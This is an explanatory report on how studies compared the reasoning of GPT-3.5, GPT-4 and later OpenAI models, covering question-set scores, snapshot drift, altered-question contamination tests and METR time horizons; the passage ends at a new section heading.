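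A program marked the answers by exact match, which the researchers thought might be too strict. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's average to 60.3% and GPT-4's to 75.8%, so the gap between them stayed about the same. The April paper says its baseline GPT-3.5 test included one solved example, but the October paper lists the same scores on three of the sets as results without any. In the October data, one example was worth about four points, so a labeling mistake would account for only a small part of a 20-point lead.

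### Eleven question sets, sorted by type of reasoning

In *GPT-3.5 vs GPT-4*, López Espejel, Ettifouri and colleagues (2023) at the French company Novelis ran a broader test with far fewer questions per set. They took 30 questions from each of eleven sets and marked the answers by hand. The table shows the number of correct answers with the prompts they chose for each set.

| Type of reasoning | Question set | GPT-3.5, of 30 | GPT-4, of 30 |
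|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive: applying given rules | bAbI, task 15 | 26 | 30 |
| Deductive | EntailmentBank | 25 | 27 |
| Inductive: generalising from cases | bAbI, task 16 | 14 | 28 |
| Inductive | CLUTRR, on family relationships | 2 | 11 |
| Abductive: finding the best explanation | αNLI | 19 | 25 |
| Mathematical | Math | 15 | 21 |
| Common sense | CommonsenseQA | 21 | 25 |
| Common sense | PiQA | 24 | 29 |
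| Common sense | Pep-3k | 15 | 18 |
| Causal | E-Care | 14 | 25 |
| Multi-hop: combining several texts | HotpotQA | 16 | 17 |

GPT-4 leads in every row. If the models were equally good and never tied, the chance of that would be 1 in 2,048. Over all 330 questions, GPT-3.5 scores 57.9% and GPT-4 scores 77.6%, a gain of about 20 points with a standard error of less than 4.

The individual rows are much weaker evidence. With 30 questions and scores near 50%, the standard error of a difference is about 13 points, or four questions. Only bAbI's task 16, CLUTRR and E-Care show gains of about three standard errors or more. The table is not enough to conclude, for instance, that GPT-4 improved more at mathematics than at multi-hop reasoning.

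Both models answered the same questions, so their results can be compared question by question. On E-Care, GPT-4 missed five questions, and GPT-3.5 missed those five plus eleven others. The standard error of the gain is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, where *b* is the number of questions that only the new model gets right, *c* is the number that only the old one gets right, and *n* is the total number of questions. For E-Care this gives 8.8 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for separate samples. On αNLI the models shared only one error. GPT-4 correctly answered ten questions that GPT-3.5 had missed, but missed four that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly.

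López Espejel and colleagues also compared their GPT-3.5 scores with those from an earlier study by Bang and colleagues, which used different samples of 30 from the same sets. GPT-3.5 gave 13 correct answers on CLUTRR in the earlier study and two in the new one, 28 and 15 on Pep-3k, and eight and 16 on HotpotQA. Some of these gaps between two tests of the same model are larger than the gaps between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Different samples explain part of them, and the rest may be due to different prompts and possibly to changes to ChatGPT between the studies.

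The wording of the prompt could hide the difference between the models. On bAbI's task 16, GPT-3.5 answered one question correctly and GPT-4 answered two when the prompt contained only the facts and the question. When the prompt also asked for a reasonable inference by inductive reasoning, they answered 14 and 28 correctly.

Some answers also show that a model can answer correctly without reasoning correctly. One question listed the species and colours of several animals, including a green frog called Brian, and asked for the colour of another frog, Lily. GPT-3.5 answered "green", but it justified this with the usual colour of frogs and did not mention Brian. GPT-4 made a mistake on a deductive question whose premises were that wolves are afraid of mice and that Gertrude is a wolf. It declined to conclude that Gertrude fears mice, on the grounds that real wolves do not.

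### Trick questions and an algorithms exam

Psychologists use the cognitive reflection test to see whether people reject a tempting wrong answer. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) tested language models on 150 new variants of its three classic puzzles. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The tempting answer for the price of the rice cooker is $160, but the correct answer is $80. The paper also included 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills.

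GPT-4 answered 97% of the 200 questions correctly, ChatGPT 79.5% and an older model, text-davinci-003, only 10.5%. The models are unlikely to have memorised these exact questions, because the wording was new, but they may have learned from the classic puzzles, which are famous and have the same structure.

The 150 puzzles are 50 versions each of three problems, so a model that masters one method can gain dozens of points at once. ChatGPT's errors were clustered too, with 19 of the 41 coming from a single type, in which something doubles in size every day and the solver must find when it was half its final size. The ordinary standard error of the 17.5-point gain, about 3 points, is too small because it treats the questions as independent.

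The larger jump occurred before GPT-4. Hagendorff and Fabi call text-davinci-003 a version of GPT-3, but other researchers, including Zheng and colleagues, class it as GPT-3.5, the same family as the original ChatGPT. By that classification, GPT-3.5 scored either 10.5% or 79.5% on the same questions, depending on the version.

The older model could do the arithmetic. It solved all of the puzzles about prices when the researchers removed the phrase "more than". It also nearly matched ChatGPT once the prompt included enough solved examples. Hagendorff and Fabi think that OpenAI probably trained the later models to write out chains of thought, but they write that they could not confirm this because the company had published so few technical details.

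The gain was smaller on the algorithms exam that Bordt and von Luxburg gave both models, where GPT-4 scored 3.5 points higher out of 40. It did better on six of the ten exercises, worse on two and the same on two. If the models were equally good, the eight exercises on which their scores differed would split at least this unevenly about 29% of the time. The graders also missed a mistake by GPT-3.5 that would have lowered its score by half a point, and GPT-4's answers were not graded blind, which adds further uncertainty.

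The exam is still useful because it shows where the models differed. GPT-4 correctly answered some of the harder multiple-choice questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, and found the shortest paths through a network described in text. Both models scored zero on one exercise that included drawing graphs. GPT-3.5 did well on dynamic programming, which most students found hard, but poorly at tracing the steps of standard algorithms, which they found easy.

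GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on whole question sets scored by a program, small samples marked by hand, reworded trick questions and a new university exam. These tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more informative than any one result. GPT-4 led by around 20 points on the logic exams and the eleven mixed sets, 17.5 on the trick questions and 9 on the algorithms exam. The size of the gain in "reasoning" depends so much on the task and the prompt that no single number describes it.

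### The same questions in March and June 2023

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are each a single, unchanging model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested this by giving identical questions to the March and June snapshots of both models. In the result that drew the most attention, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

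Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that every number in the test was prime. A model could therefore score 100% by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "composite", without doing any mathematics. They tried 500 composite numbers and found the reverse pattern. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", while GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In their view, all four versions were equally bad at the task.

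Chen and colleagues then revised their study, adding 500 composite numbers and a second problem, which asked how many "happy numbers" lie in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. All prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Test | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
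|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, 1,000 numbers | 49.6% | 76.2% | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers, 500 ranges | 30.6% | 48.2% | 83.6% | 35.2% |

The revised prime test confirms part of the objection. In June, GPT-4 answered "composite" for 98.7% of the numbers (the paper's 99.7% is an addition error), so its accuracy of 51.1% was barely above the 50% that always answering "composite" would score on a balanced test. The March score of 84.0% looks like real ability, but the new composites were much easier than those Narayanan and Kapoor had used. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, while Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes above 30, so that checking the last digit would not help.

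That difference matters because about 67% of the composites in the range are even or end in 5. A model that checked only the last digit and called everything else prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, for a total of about 84%, almost exactly GPT-4's March score. This does not prove that GPT-4 worked this way, but the revised test cannot rule it out.

Chen and colleagues read GPT-4's reasoning for eight random numbers and judged it mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. For 19,997, however, GPT-4 listed the possible prime factors and stated that none divided the number, without showing any of the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such an answer as a pretence of checking the factors. In another case, GPT-4 wrote that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, although 3 × 1,441 = 4,323.

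The happy-number test gives firmer evidence of change. The answer is a count, so a bias towards "yes" or "no" cannot produce it, and a fixed guess is unlikely to reach 83.6% accuracy. GPT-4 had therefore become much worse at this task under this prompt.

### Lost capabilities and changed habits

A model can fail a question because it cannot solve it or because the prompt no longer gets it to use an ability it has. Narayanan and Kapoor called this the difference between capability and behaviour. They argued that a chatbot acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which OpenAI would not repeat for a routine update. Fine-tuning, a form of post-training, is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out or suppress those capabilities.

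The happy-number results fit that account. GPT-4's answers averaged 2,163.5 characters in March and only 10 in June. Asking it to think step by step raised its score by 56.6 points in March but by only 3.2 in June. Subtracting these gains from the scores gives about 27% for March and 32% for June without the instruction. The June version was therefore no worse without the instruction, but it had stopped writing out the steps when asked and so lost most of the benefit.

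On the prime test in March, GPT-3.5 often wrote "No" first and then worked through steps that led to "yes", so the scoring marked it wrong based on its first word. In June it usually gave the steps first. This change in order may account for a large part of its apparent progress in mathematics.

Trying other prompts is the direct way to tell whether a model has lost a capability or only behaves differently. If one of them restores the old performance, the capability is still there, but failure is harder to interpret because nobody can try every prompt. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said the capability remained and needed only slightly different prompts. They acknowledged that a change in how the model answers can still break software that depends on the old behaviour.

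Their description of training fits the models of 2023 better than the reasoning models that followed. Post-training can add capability to these later models as well as change how they tend to respond, so an update to a current model could do either.

Even a change in how a model tends to answer can reverse a comparison between generations. In March, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 34 points on primes and 53 on happy numbers, but in June GPT-3.5 led by 25 and 13. A report that one model beat the other, without naming the snapshots, would be right for one month and wrong for the other. Testing more questions would not help, because the standard error measures uncertainty only about the snapshot tested, not about a later one with the same name.

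OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that some tasks might get worse while most measures improved, according to Scientific American. OpenAI offered developers dated snapshots of its models, but Narayanan and Kapoor complained that these stayed available for only a few months, which made older results hard to reproduce. *GLoRE* names the snapshots it used, both from March 2023. *LogicBench* (2024), another logic test, gives only the month, January 2024, and warns that repeating the test might produce different scores because the models change regularly. GPT-5's automatic routing made product names even less precise.

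### Later models on the logic questions

By 2025, reasoning models had largely closed the gap that GPT-4 left on the civil-service questions. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested seven reasoning models on LogiEval, a collection of 6,235 exam questions. The part of LogiEval on analysing arguments is probably the new civil-service set of 2023, since both have 1,354 questions and the two studies share a lead author. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini scored 89.9% on this part, above the human average of 85.2%.

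If the questions are the same, scores rose from 38.4% for GPT-3.5 to 58.5% for GPT-4 and 89.9% for o4-mini. After correcting for guesses among four options, the models solved roughly 18%, 45% and 87%. The questions had been public for about two years when o4-mini was tested, so contamination may have raised its score. It also writes a long chain of thought before answering, which the earlier models in *GLoRE*'s main test were not instructed to do. All seven models scored between 81% and 90%, so the set is of little use for distinguishing between newer ones.

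Results on other kinds of question varied more. o4-mini scored 79.8% across all of LogiEval but only 54.9% on syllogisms. The paper describes the syllogism score as nearly random on five-option questions, but random guessing would give 20%.

Liu and colleagues also built a harder subset of 1,617 questions that a small Chinese model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, kept getting wrong. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 38.0% on it. The researchers conclude that some weaknesses in reasoning persist regardless of a model's size. This may be true, but selecting questions that a model gets wrong also selects ambiguous questions and ones with a wrong answer key, which any model would appear to fail. The result also dates from spring 2025, before GPT-5, so it doesn't establish a limit on what current models can do.

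High scores on exam questions also did not rule out inconsistent answers. Jiang (2025), in *Diagnostic evaluation of logical reasoning capability of large language models*, gave GPT-4.1 and another GPT model computer-generated ordering puzzles, much like the one about the race between Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dov. Accuracy fell as the puzzles became more complex and differed between logically equivalent wordings. A fixed set that asks each question in only one way cannot detect differences caused by wording.

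## Tests with altered or newly written questions

Researchers can test whether a model works out its answers or relies on similar questions from its training by changing whatever it could have memorised while keeping the required reasoning the same. They take a drop in accuracy as a sign that the model relied on familiar material. Liu and colleagues' new civil-service questions partly followed this design, but several teams ran more careful versions in 2023 and 2024. The results depended heavily on what the teams changed. GPT-4 was no less accurate on newly written school mathematics problems, but its accuracy at adding two-digit numbers fell by 60 percentage points when the sums were in base 9.

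### What a drop in accuracy measures

Suppose a model can work out a share *s* of the questions by a method that would serve equally well on new ones, and gets a further share *m* right only because the material is familiar. Its accuracy on the familiar questions is *s* + *m*. If the altered questions are exactly as hard, its accuracy on them is *s*, and the drop equals *m*. If they are harder, the model also fails a share *h* that it could otherwise have worked out:

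drop = (*s* + *m*) − (*s* − *h*) = *m* + *h*

The test therefore measures reliance on familiar material only if *h* is small. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, an extra clause makes the text longer, and an unusual instruction may be ambiguous. Researchers can keep *h* small or estimate it by having people solve both versions, or by checking separately that the model understood a changed rule.

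A model with a smaller drop than another can still do worse on the altered questions. A model that falls from 20% to zero loses 20 points, while one that falls from 50% to 10% loses 40 but can still answer some of them. A model that scores close to 100% on both versions may have a weakness that only harder questions would expose.

### New school mathematics problems

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on GSM-8K could have come partly from familiarity, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on part of the benchmark's training set. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested both models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the same style. The company Scale AI paid people to write the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM-8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a set number of steps. Other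 people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. The team also removed some problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM-8K.

The two sets seem to be about equally hard. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM-8K problems and 4.36 new ones. Others tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The team also compared the sets using GPT-2, which is too old to have seen GSM-8K, but this is weak evidence because the model solved less than 1% of either set.

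GPT-3.5 scored 76.0% on GSM-8K and 75.0% on the new problems, and GPT-4 scored 91.1% and 92.3%. Neither change is much larger than one standard error. GPT-4's lead was 15 points on the old problems and 17 on the new ones, so memorised test questions can't explain the lead. The method could detect scores inflated by memorisation, since Yi-6B-Chat, a small Chinese model, fell from 43.7% to 35.7%. Among the models whose probabilities Zhang and colleagues could inspect, those that gave the GSM-8K test text a higher probability tended to drop more on the new problems.

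GPT-4's score on GSM1k could still reflect familiarity with this type of problem. The GSM1k problems were written to resemble those of GSM-8K, so practice on the GSM-8K training problems could have raised GPT-4's score on both sets. That practice would still have taught a skill that carries over to new problems, but perhaps only to those of this type.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made a more radical change by altering the rules of 11 tasks that models did well. One example is addition in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. In 45 + 38, the right-hand column adds up to thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so it gives 4 and carries 1. The next column is 4 + 3 + 1, or eight, so the answer is 84. A model that uses ordinary addition would answer 83.

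The table shows accuracy on seven of the tasks, first under the usual rules and then under the altered ones. The models were the March 2023 snapshots, prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Altered rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 99.0% → 9.8% | 98.2% → 38.6% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 65.4% → 42.0% | 98.8% → 82.7% |
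| Working out what Python code does | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 54.0% → 10.6% | 73.5% → 24.8% |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | Different key | 44.6% → 21.8% | 64.3% → 44.9% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 60.2% → 48.9% | 87.8% → 53.6% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 37.0% → 7.0% | 100% → 61.0% |
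| Placing objects by compass direction | Directions turned by 180° | 82.0% → 29.0% | 98.0% → 9.0% |

GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on six of the seven altered tasks, but its score dropped less on only three: addition, logic and melodies. Addition gives the clearest comparison because both models started near 100%. GPT-4 lost 60 points and GPT-3.5 lost 89. In chess, GPT-3.5 started too low to drop far. Half the openings were legal, so guessing would give 50%. After correcting for guessing, GPT-3.5 fell from about 20% solved to none, and GPT-4 also lost nearly all of its ability, falling from 76% to 7%.

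GPT-4 did worse than the older model on the altered compass task, even though it understood the rule well enough to give the new directions correctly every time in a separate check. Google's PaLM-2 scored 91% on the same task, so the task was not especially hard in itself. In the check for addition, the models had to name the number that follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 was correct 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 77%, so misunderstanding can explain only part of their drops in addition. It may explain much more of GPT-3.5's failure with the altered Python, where it passed only 26% of the checks.

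Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures that worked only under the usual rules. GPT-4 did better in base 16 (74.0%) and base 8 (60.2%), which are common in computing, than in base 11 (56.5%) or base 9. It got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9, probably because it had learned a procedure for carrying at ten that it could not reliably adapt to carrying at nine. Wu and colleagues suggested instead that it had memorised the base 10 answers, because its accuracy in that base declined slowly as the numbers got longer. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for recall to be a likely explanation.

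With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy at two-digit addition rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and from 60.2% to 99.9% in base 8. Wu and colleagues emphasised the gap that remained in base 9, but the examples had closed about four-fifths of the original gap without any change to the model.

Some of the altered tasks may also have been slightly harder. For instance, sums have more digits on average in base 9, and a musician who recalls a melody in its usual key has to take an extra step to name a note in another key. Wu and colleagues expect that people given enough time could adapt to the new rules, though perhaps with more errors at first. They see reasoning and reciting as a continuum and think a model can do some of each on the same task.

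### Ciphers and likely answers

Reliance on familiar material can also show up when the rule stays the same and only the answer becomes less likely. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png", and moving each letter back 13 places decodes it. The steps are the same for any message, so a system that follows them should decode a strange sentence as accurately as an ordinary one.

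In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this with 100 ordinary sentences from a news site. They made less likely versions by swapping in improbable words of the same length, and even less likely ones by shuffling the words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of the ordinary sentences and also did worse on the less likely versions.

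The researchers explain this through the way language models learn. A model trained to predict text has to find a probable answer given its input, and by Bayes' rule

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

If the model had mastered the cipher, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second factor, how common the answer is, would not matter. If the model is unsure, the second factor can determine its answer. Suppose a sentence about building a bridge ends in "their owl", and the model's imperfect decoding favours "owl" over "own" by 10 to 1. If "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" in that position, the combined odds favour "own" by 100 to 1. GPT-4 mistakenly wrote "own" when the researchers changed the last word of such a sentence to "owl".

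Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 decoded 82%, 76% and about 50% of ordinary sentences with the commonly used shifts of 1, 3 and 13, respectively. It decoded less than 3% with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2, which is very unlikely to be harder than both 1 and 3. GPT-3.5 decoded none with any shift except 13.

GPT-3.5 was too poor at ciphers for a fair comparison of the drops in accuracy, but GPT-4's drop was smaller on two other tasks. Both models could put words in alphabetical order, but when they had to use reverse alphabetical order, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 76% to 15% and GPT-4's from 80% to 32%. When the models joined the first letters of several words to spell a new word, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 39% for common words to 18% for rare ones, and GPT-4's fell from 76% to 67%.

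McCoy and colleagues used plain prompts that did not ask for intermediate steps, and acknowledged that better prompts could raise the scores considerably. They claimed only that some questions are harder for language models than others, not that the models cannot answer the harder ones. Testing the easier and harder questions in the same way is enough to support this claim about relative difficulty.

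### The argument that GPT-4 could not reason

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), Konstantine Arkoudas concluded that the model was "utterly incapable of reasoning", despite occasional brilliance and a large improvement over GPT-3.5. He defined reasoning as drawing conclusions from given information and justifying them, and focused on deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. He distrusted public question sets because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on. He also considered OpenAI's search for matching strings between test questions and training data inadequate.

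He therefore wrote most of his 21 problems from scratch and reworked some classics so that GPT-4 would be less likely to recognise them. He also read its explanations, because a model can choose the right option for a bad reason. By his account, GPT-4 solved none of the problems. In one, he told it to pick two numbers in a certain range and multiply them. It chose 1,405 and 1,421 and gave the product as 1,996,025 instead of 1,996,505.

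Arkoudas anticipated the objection that people make mistakes too. He argued that trained reasoners make mistakes when tired or careless and then correct them, whereas GPT-4's errors showed that it lacked basic concepts such as logical entailment. He would conclude that a person who consistently made such errors could not reason, and would suspect that any impressive answers came from memorisation or cheating.

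One objection is that Arkoudas chose the problems by hand, and someone looking for failures can find 21 even in a model that solves most problems. Zero out of 21 would be strong evidence if the problems were a random sample of simple reasoning problems, because a model that could solve more than about 13% of such problems would get at least one right at least 95% of the time. McCoy and colleagues also looked for tasks that would be hard for GPT-4, but unlike Arkoudas they compared matched versions of each task, so their choice of tasks does not undermine the comparison.

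A weaker objection is that he reported conversations instead of success rates over many attempts. He acknowledged that GPT-4's answers vary from run to run, but found that its errors usually recurred. If GPT-4 had a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, its chance of failing all 21 would be about 1 in 1,800. Repeated attempts might have produced a few correct answers, but they probably would not have changed the overall result.

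The weakest step in Arkoudas's argument is the inference from these failures to a complete lack of ability. His comparison with a person assumes that someone who fails a simple problem cannot really have solved a harder one of the same kind. That is reasonable for people, whose related skills tend to develop together, but GPT-4 could decode text shifted by 3 letters and not text shifted by 2. Failure with one prompt is also poor evidence of inability, given how much Wu and colleagues' worked examples improved base-9 addition. GPT-4 also got 67 of their 81 logic problems right when the premises contradicted common sense, which is hard to explain if it could not deduce at all. Arkoudas could reply that those scores don't show whether the explanations were sound.

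Part of the dispute is about what "reason" means. His examples are good evidence that GPT-4 could not reason reliably, with a sound justification each time, but poor evidence that it had no reasoning ability. He limited his conclusion to GPT-4 and left open whether a later language model might reason well, although he thought it implausible.

### Results for GPT-4o and o1

By late 2024, researchers could run altered-question tests on OpenAI's first reasoning models. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM-8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 combinations of names and numbers. They also made versions with more conditions, and others with a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. They did not report results for GPT-3.5 or the original GPT-4. The four OpenAI models they tested scored as follows:

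| Version of the questions | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| New names and numbers | 91.7% | 94.9% | 94.5% | 92.7% |
| Two more conditions | 72.4% | 88.0% | 89.1% | 94.0% |
| An irrelevant clause | 54.1% | 63.1% | 66.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o's score. The score of o1-preview fell by 3.3 points, but this may be chance, since the standard error of a 96% score on 100 questions is about 2 points. The scores of many smaller models from other companies fell further, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of possible contamination and of fragile reasoning. The statistician Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected that Mirzadeh's team had used the wrong significance test. The team conceded that the drops would not be statistically significant under the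 critics' assumptions.

Slightly harder arithmetic could also have contributed, because the templates used a wider range of numbers and produced more three-digit answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much, since two of the models they checked could add numbers with up to four digits almost perfectly.

The versions with more conditions need more reasoning, so a lower score on them is not by itself evidence of memorisation. In one original question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The longer version adds a rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10. An hour then costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24 before the discount and $18 after it. When two conditions like these were added to questions, GPT-4o mini's score fell by about 19 points and GPT-4o's by 7,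 while o1-preview's did not fall. A larger model and reasoning training both seem to help, but OpenAI has not published the model sizes needed to work out how much each contributed.

Irrelevant clauses were a more persistent problem. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count. The o1-mini model subtracted five and answered 185. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and o1-preview's by 15, compared with questions in which only the names and numbers were changed.

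Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from training instead of reasoning formally. The kiwi error fits that conclusion, but ambiguous wording may explain some of the other errors. Another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models left out the donated items, which is a mistake according to the answer key. But a reader used to school problems, where every number usually matters, might well do the same. Testing people on these questions would help to separate poor reasoning from a reasonable misreading.

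*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) followed up the cipher test with a reasoning model, o1-preview, which decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. Its accuracy fell by more points than GPT-4's (45 compared with 38) but by a smaller proportion, about half rather than three quarters. It decoded the least likely sentences nearly as well as GPT-4 had decoded ordinary ones.

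With o1-preview, the gap between common and rare tasks had almost vanished. The model spelled words from the second letters of the words in a list with 99.9% accuracy, a task on which GPT-4 had scored 3%. Some of the gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, if all the words in a list began with the letter "i", o1-preview again sorted them better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more tokens to decode a rare shift cipher than a common one, even when its accuracy was the same. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may still be biased toward likely text when it writes its chain of thought or chooses between possible answers. They think letting it run code might help.

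The newest OpenAI model in any of these studies is o1-preview, from September 2024. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Arkoudas tested one newer than GPT-4. The results therefore cannot show whether irrelevant clauses or unlikely answers still cause errors in GPT-5 or GPT-6.

Ordinary benchmarks give only indirect evidence about that. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected published scores on 52 benchmarks for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, up to GPT-5. At least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of them, including most of those for mathematics and logic. All but two of the other 25 dated from 2024 or 2025. Deveci and Ataman point out that scores often fall when a new benchmark replaces an old one, and they doubt that high scores reflect general reasoning ability. But new benchmarks are usually both harder and less familiar, so the fall combines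 *m* and *h* in unknown proportions. The ARC-AGI tests, which use unfamiliar puzzles, have the same limitation unless testers also have a familiar version of equal difficulty.

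## Measurements from GPT-3 to GPT-6

No reasoning test is both easy enough for GPT-3 and hard enough for GPT-6, so nobody can measure the whole series with one set of questions. Researchers have compared the jumps between generations on different tests, rated tasks by how long they take people, and combined dozens of tests into one index. All of these measures show large gains that continue into late 2026. Since 2024, though, scores have also depended on how much reasoning the model does before it answers, which makes it harder to tell what improved.

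### Why one test is not enough

GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, by 2025 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had reached 93% on MMLU, and o4-mini had reached 99% on the programming test HumanEval. Researchers call such tests saturated because a better model can hardly score higher, and the few answers still marked wrong may be due to faulty answer keys.

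Harder tests cannot rank older models that all score zero, or show how far those models are from solving any of the problems. Newer models also approach the maximum score on hard tests quickly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, OpenAI reports 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of about three questions. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the same two models scored 83.0% and 97.6%. That test still separated them, but it has almost no room left to measure improvement in the next model.

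### Comparing jumps on different tests

Epoch AI compared GPT-4's gains over GPT-3 with GPT-5's gains over GPT-4, using different tests for each jump. It looked for tests that AI researchers cited widely in each period and that were difficult for the older model. Subtracting the older model's score from the newer model's showed large gains in both jumps.

Epoch AI's choice of tests partly explains this. A newer model has plenty of room to improve on tests where the older one scored badly, and developers have good reason to work on widely cited tests. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-5 was more than a minor update, but it cannot show which jump was larger, because 40 points on one test is not the same amount of progress as 40 points on another. Epoch AI acknowledges that its selection is subjective and that going from 90% to 95% may be harder than going from 50% to 55%.

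The starting point for GPT-5's gains is also uncertain. Epoch AI could not get results for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 on three of the newer tests, so it used the June 2023 snapshot for two of them and GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, for the third. It calls the resulting gains a loose lower bound because it assumes that later snapshots were better. The June snapshot may not have been better. It scored about 4 points lower than the March one on Epoch AI's own index, though the margins of error overlap, and Chen and colleagues found that it did worse on two mathematical tasks.

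### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's 50% time horizon rather than a percentage score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Tasks can take people anywhere from seconds to days, so one scale can cover both GPT-3 and GPT-6.

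METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a task's length is usually the geometric mean of their successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

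where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *b* controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. If *b* were 1, GPT-5 would have an 80% chance on a 34-minute task and a 20% chance on a nine-hour one.

The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long a model can work alone. When models succeed, they usually finish much faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

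Epoch AI reports that the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Working back from GPT-5's figure gives horizons of about 5.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 9 seconds for GPT-3. The horizon doubled roughly every six months in both periods, with 5.2 doublings in about 34 months and then 4.6 in about 29 months.

Equal multiples can represent different amounts of progress, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. It found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose almost steadily outside that range. A tenfold jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

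Counted in doublings, a little over half of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 fell in the easy range between 2 and 30 minutes, compared with just over a quarter of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the 25-fold figure probably overstates GPT-5's gain slightly. All growth beyond GPT-5 has been in the harder range.

### Time horizons of the newest models

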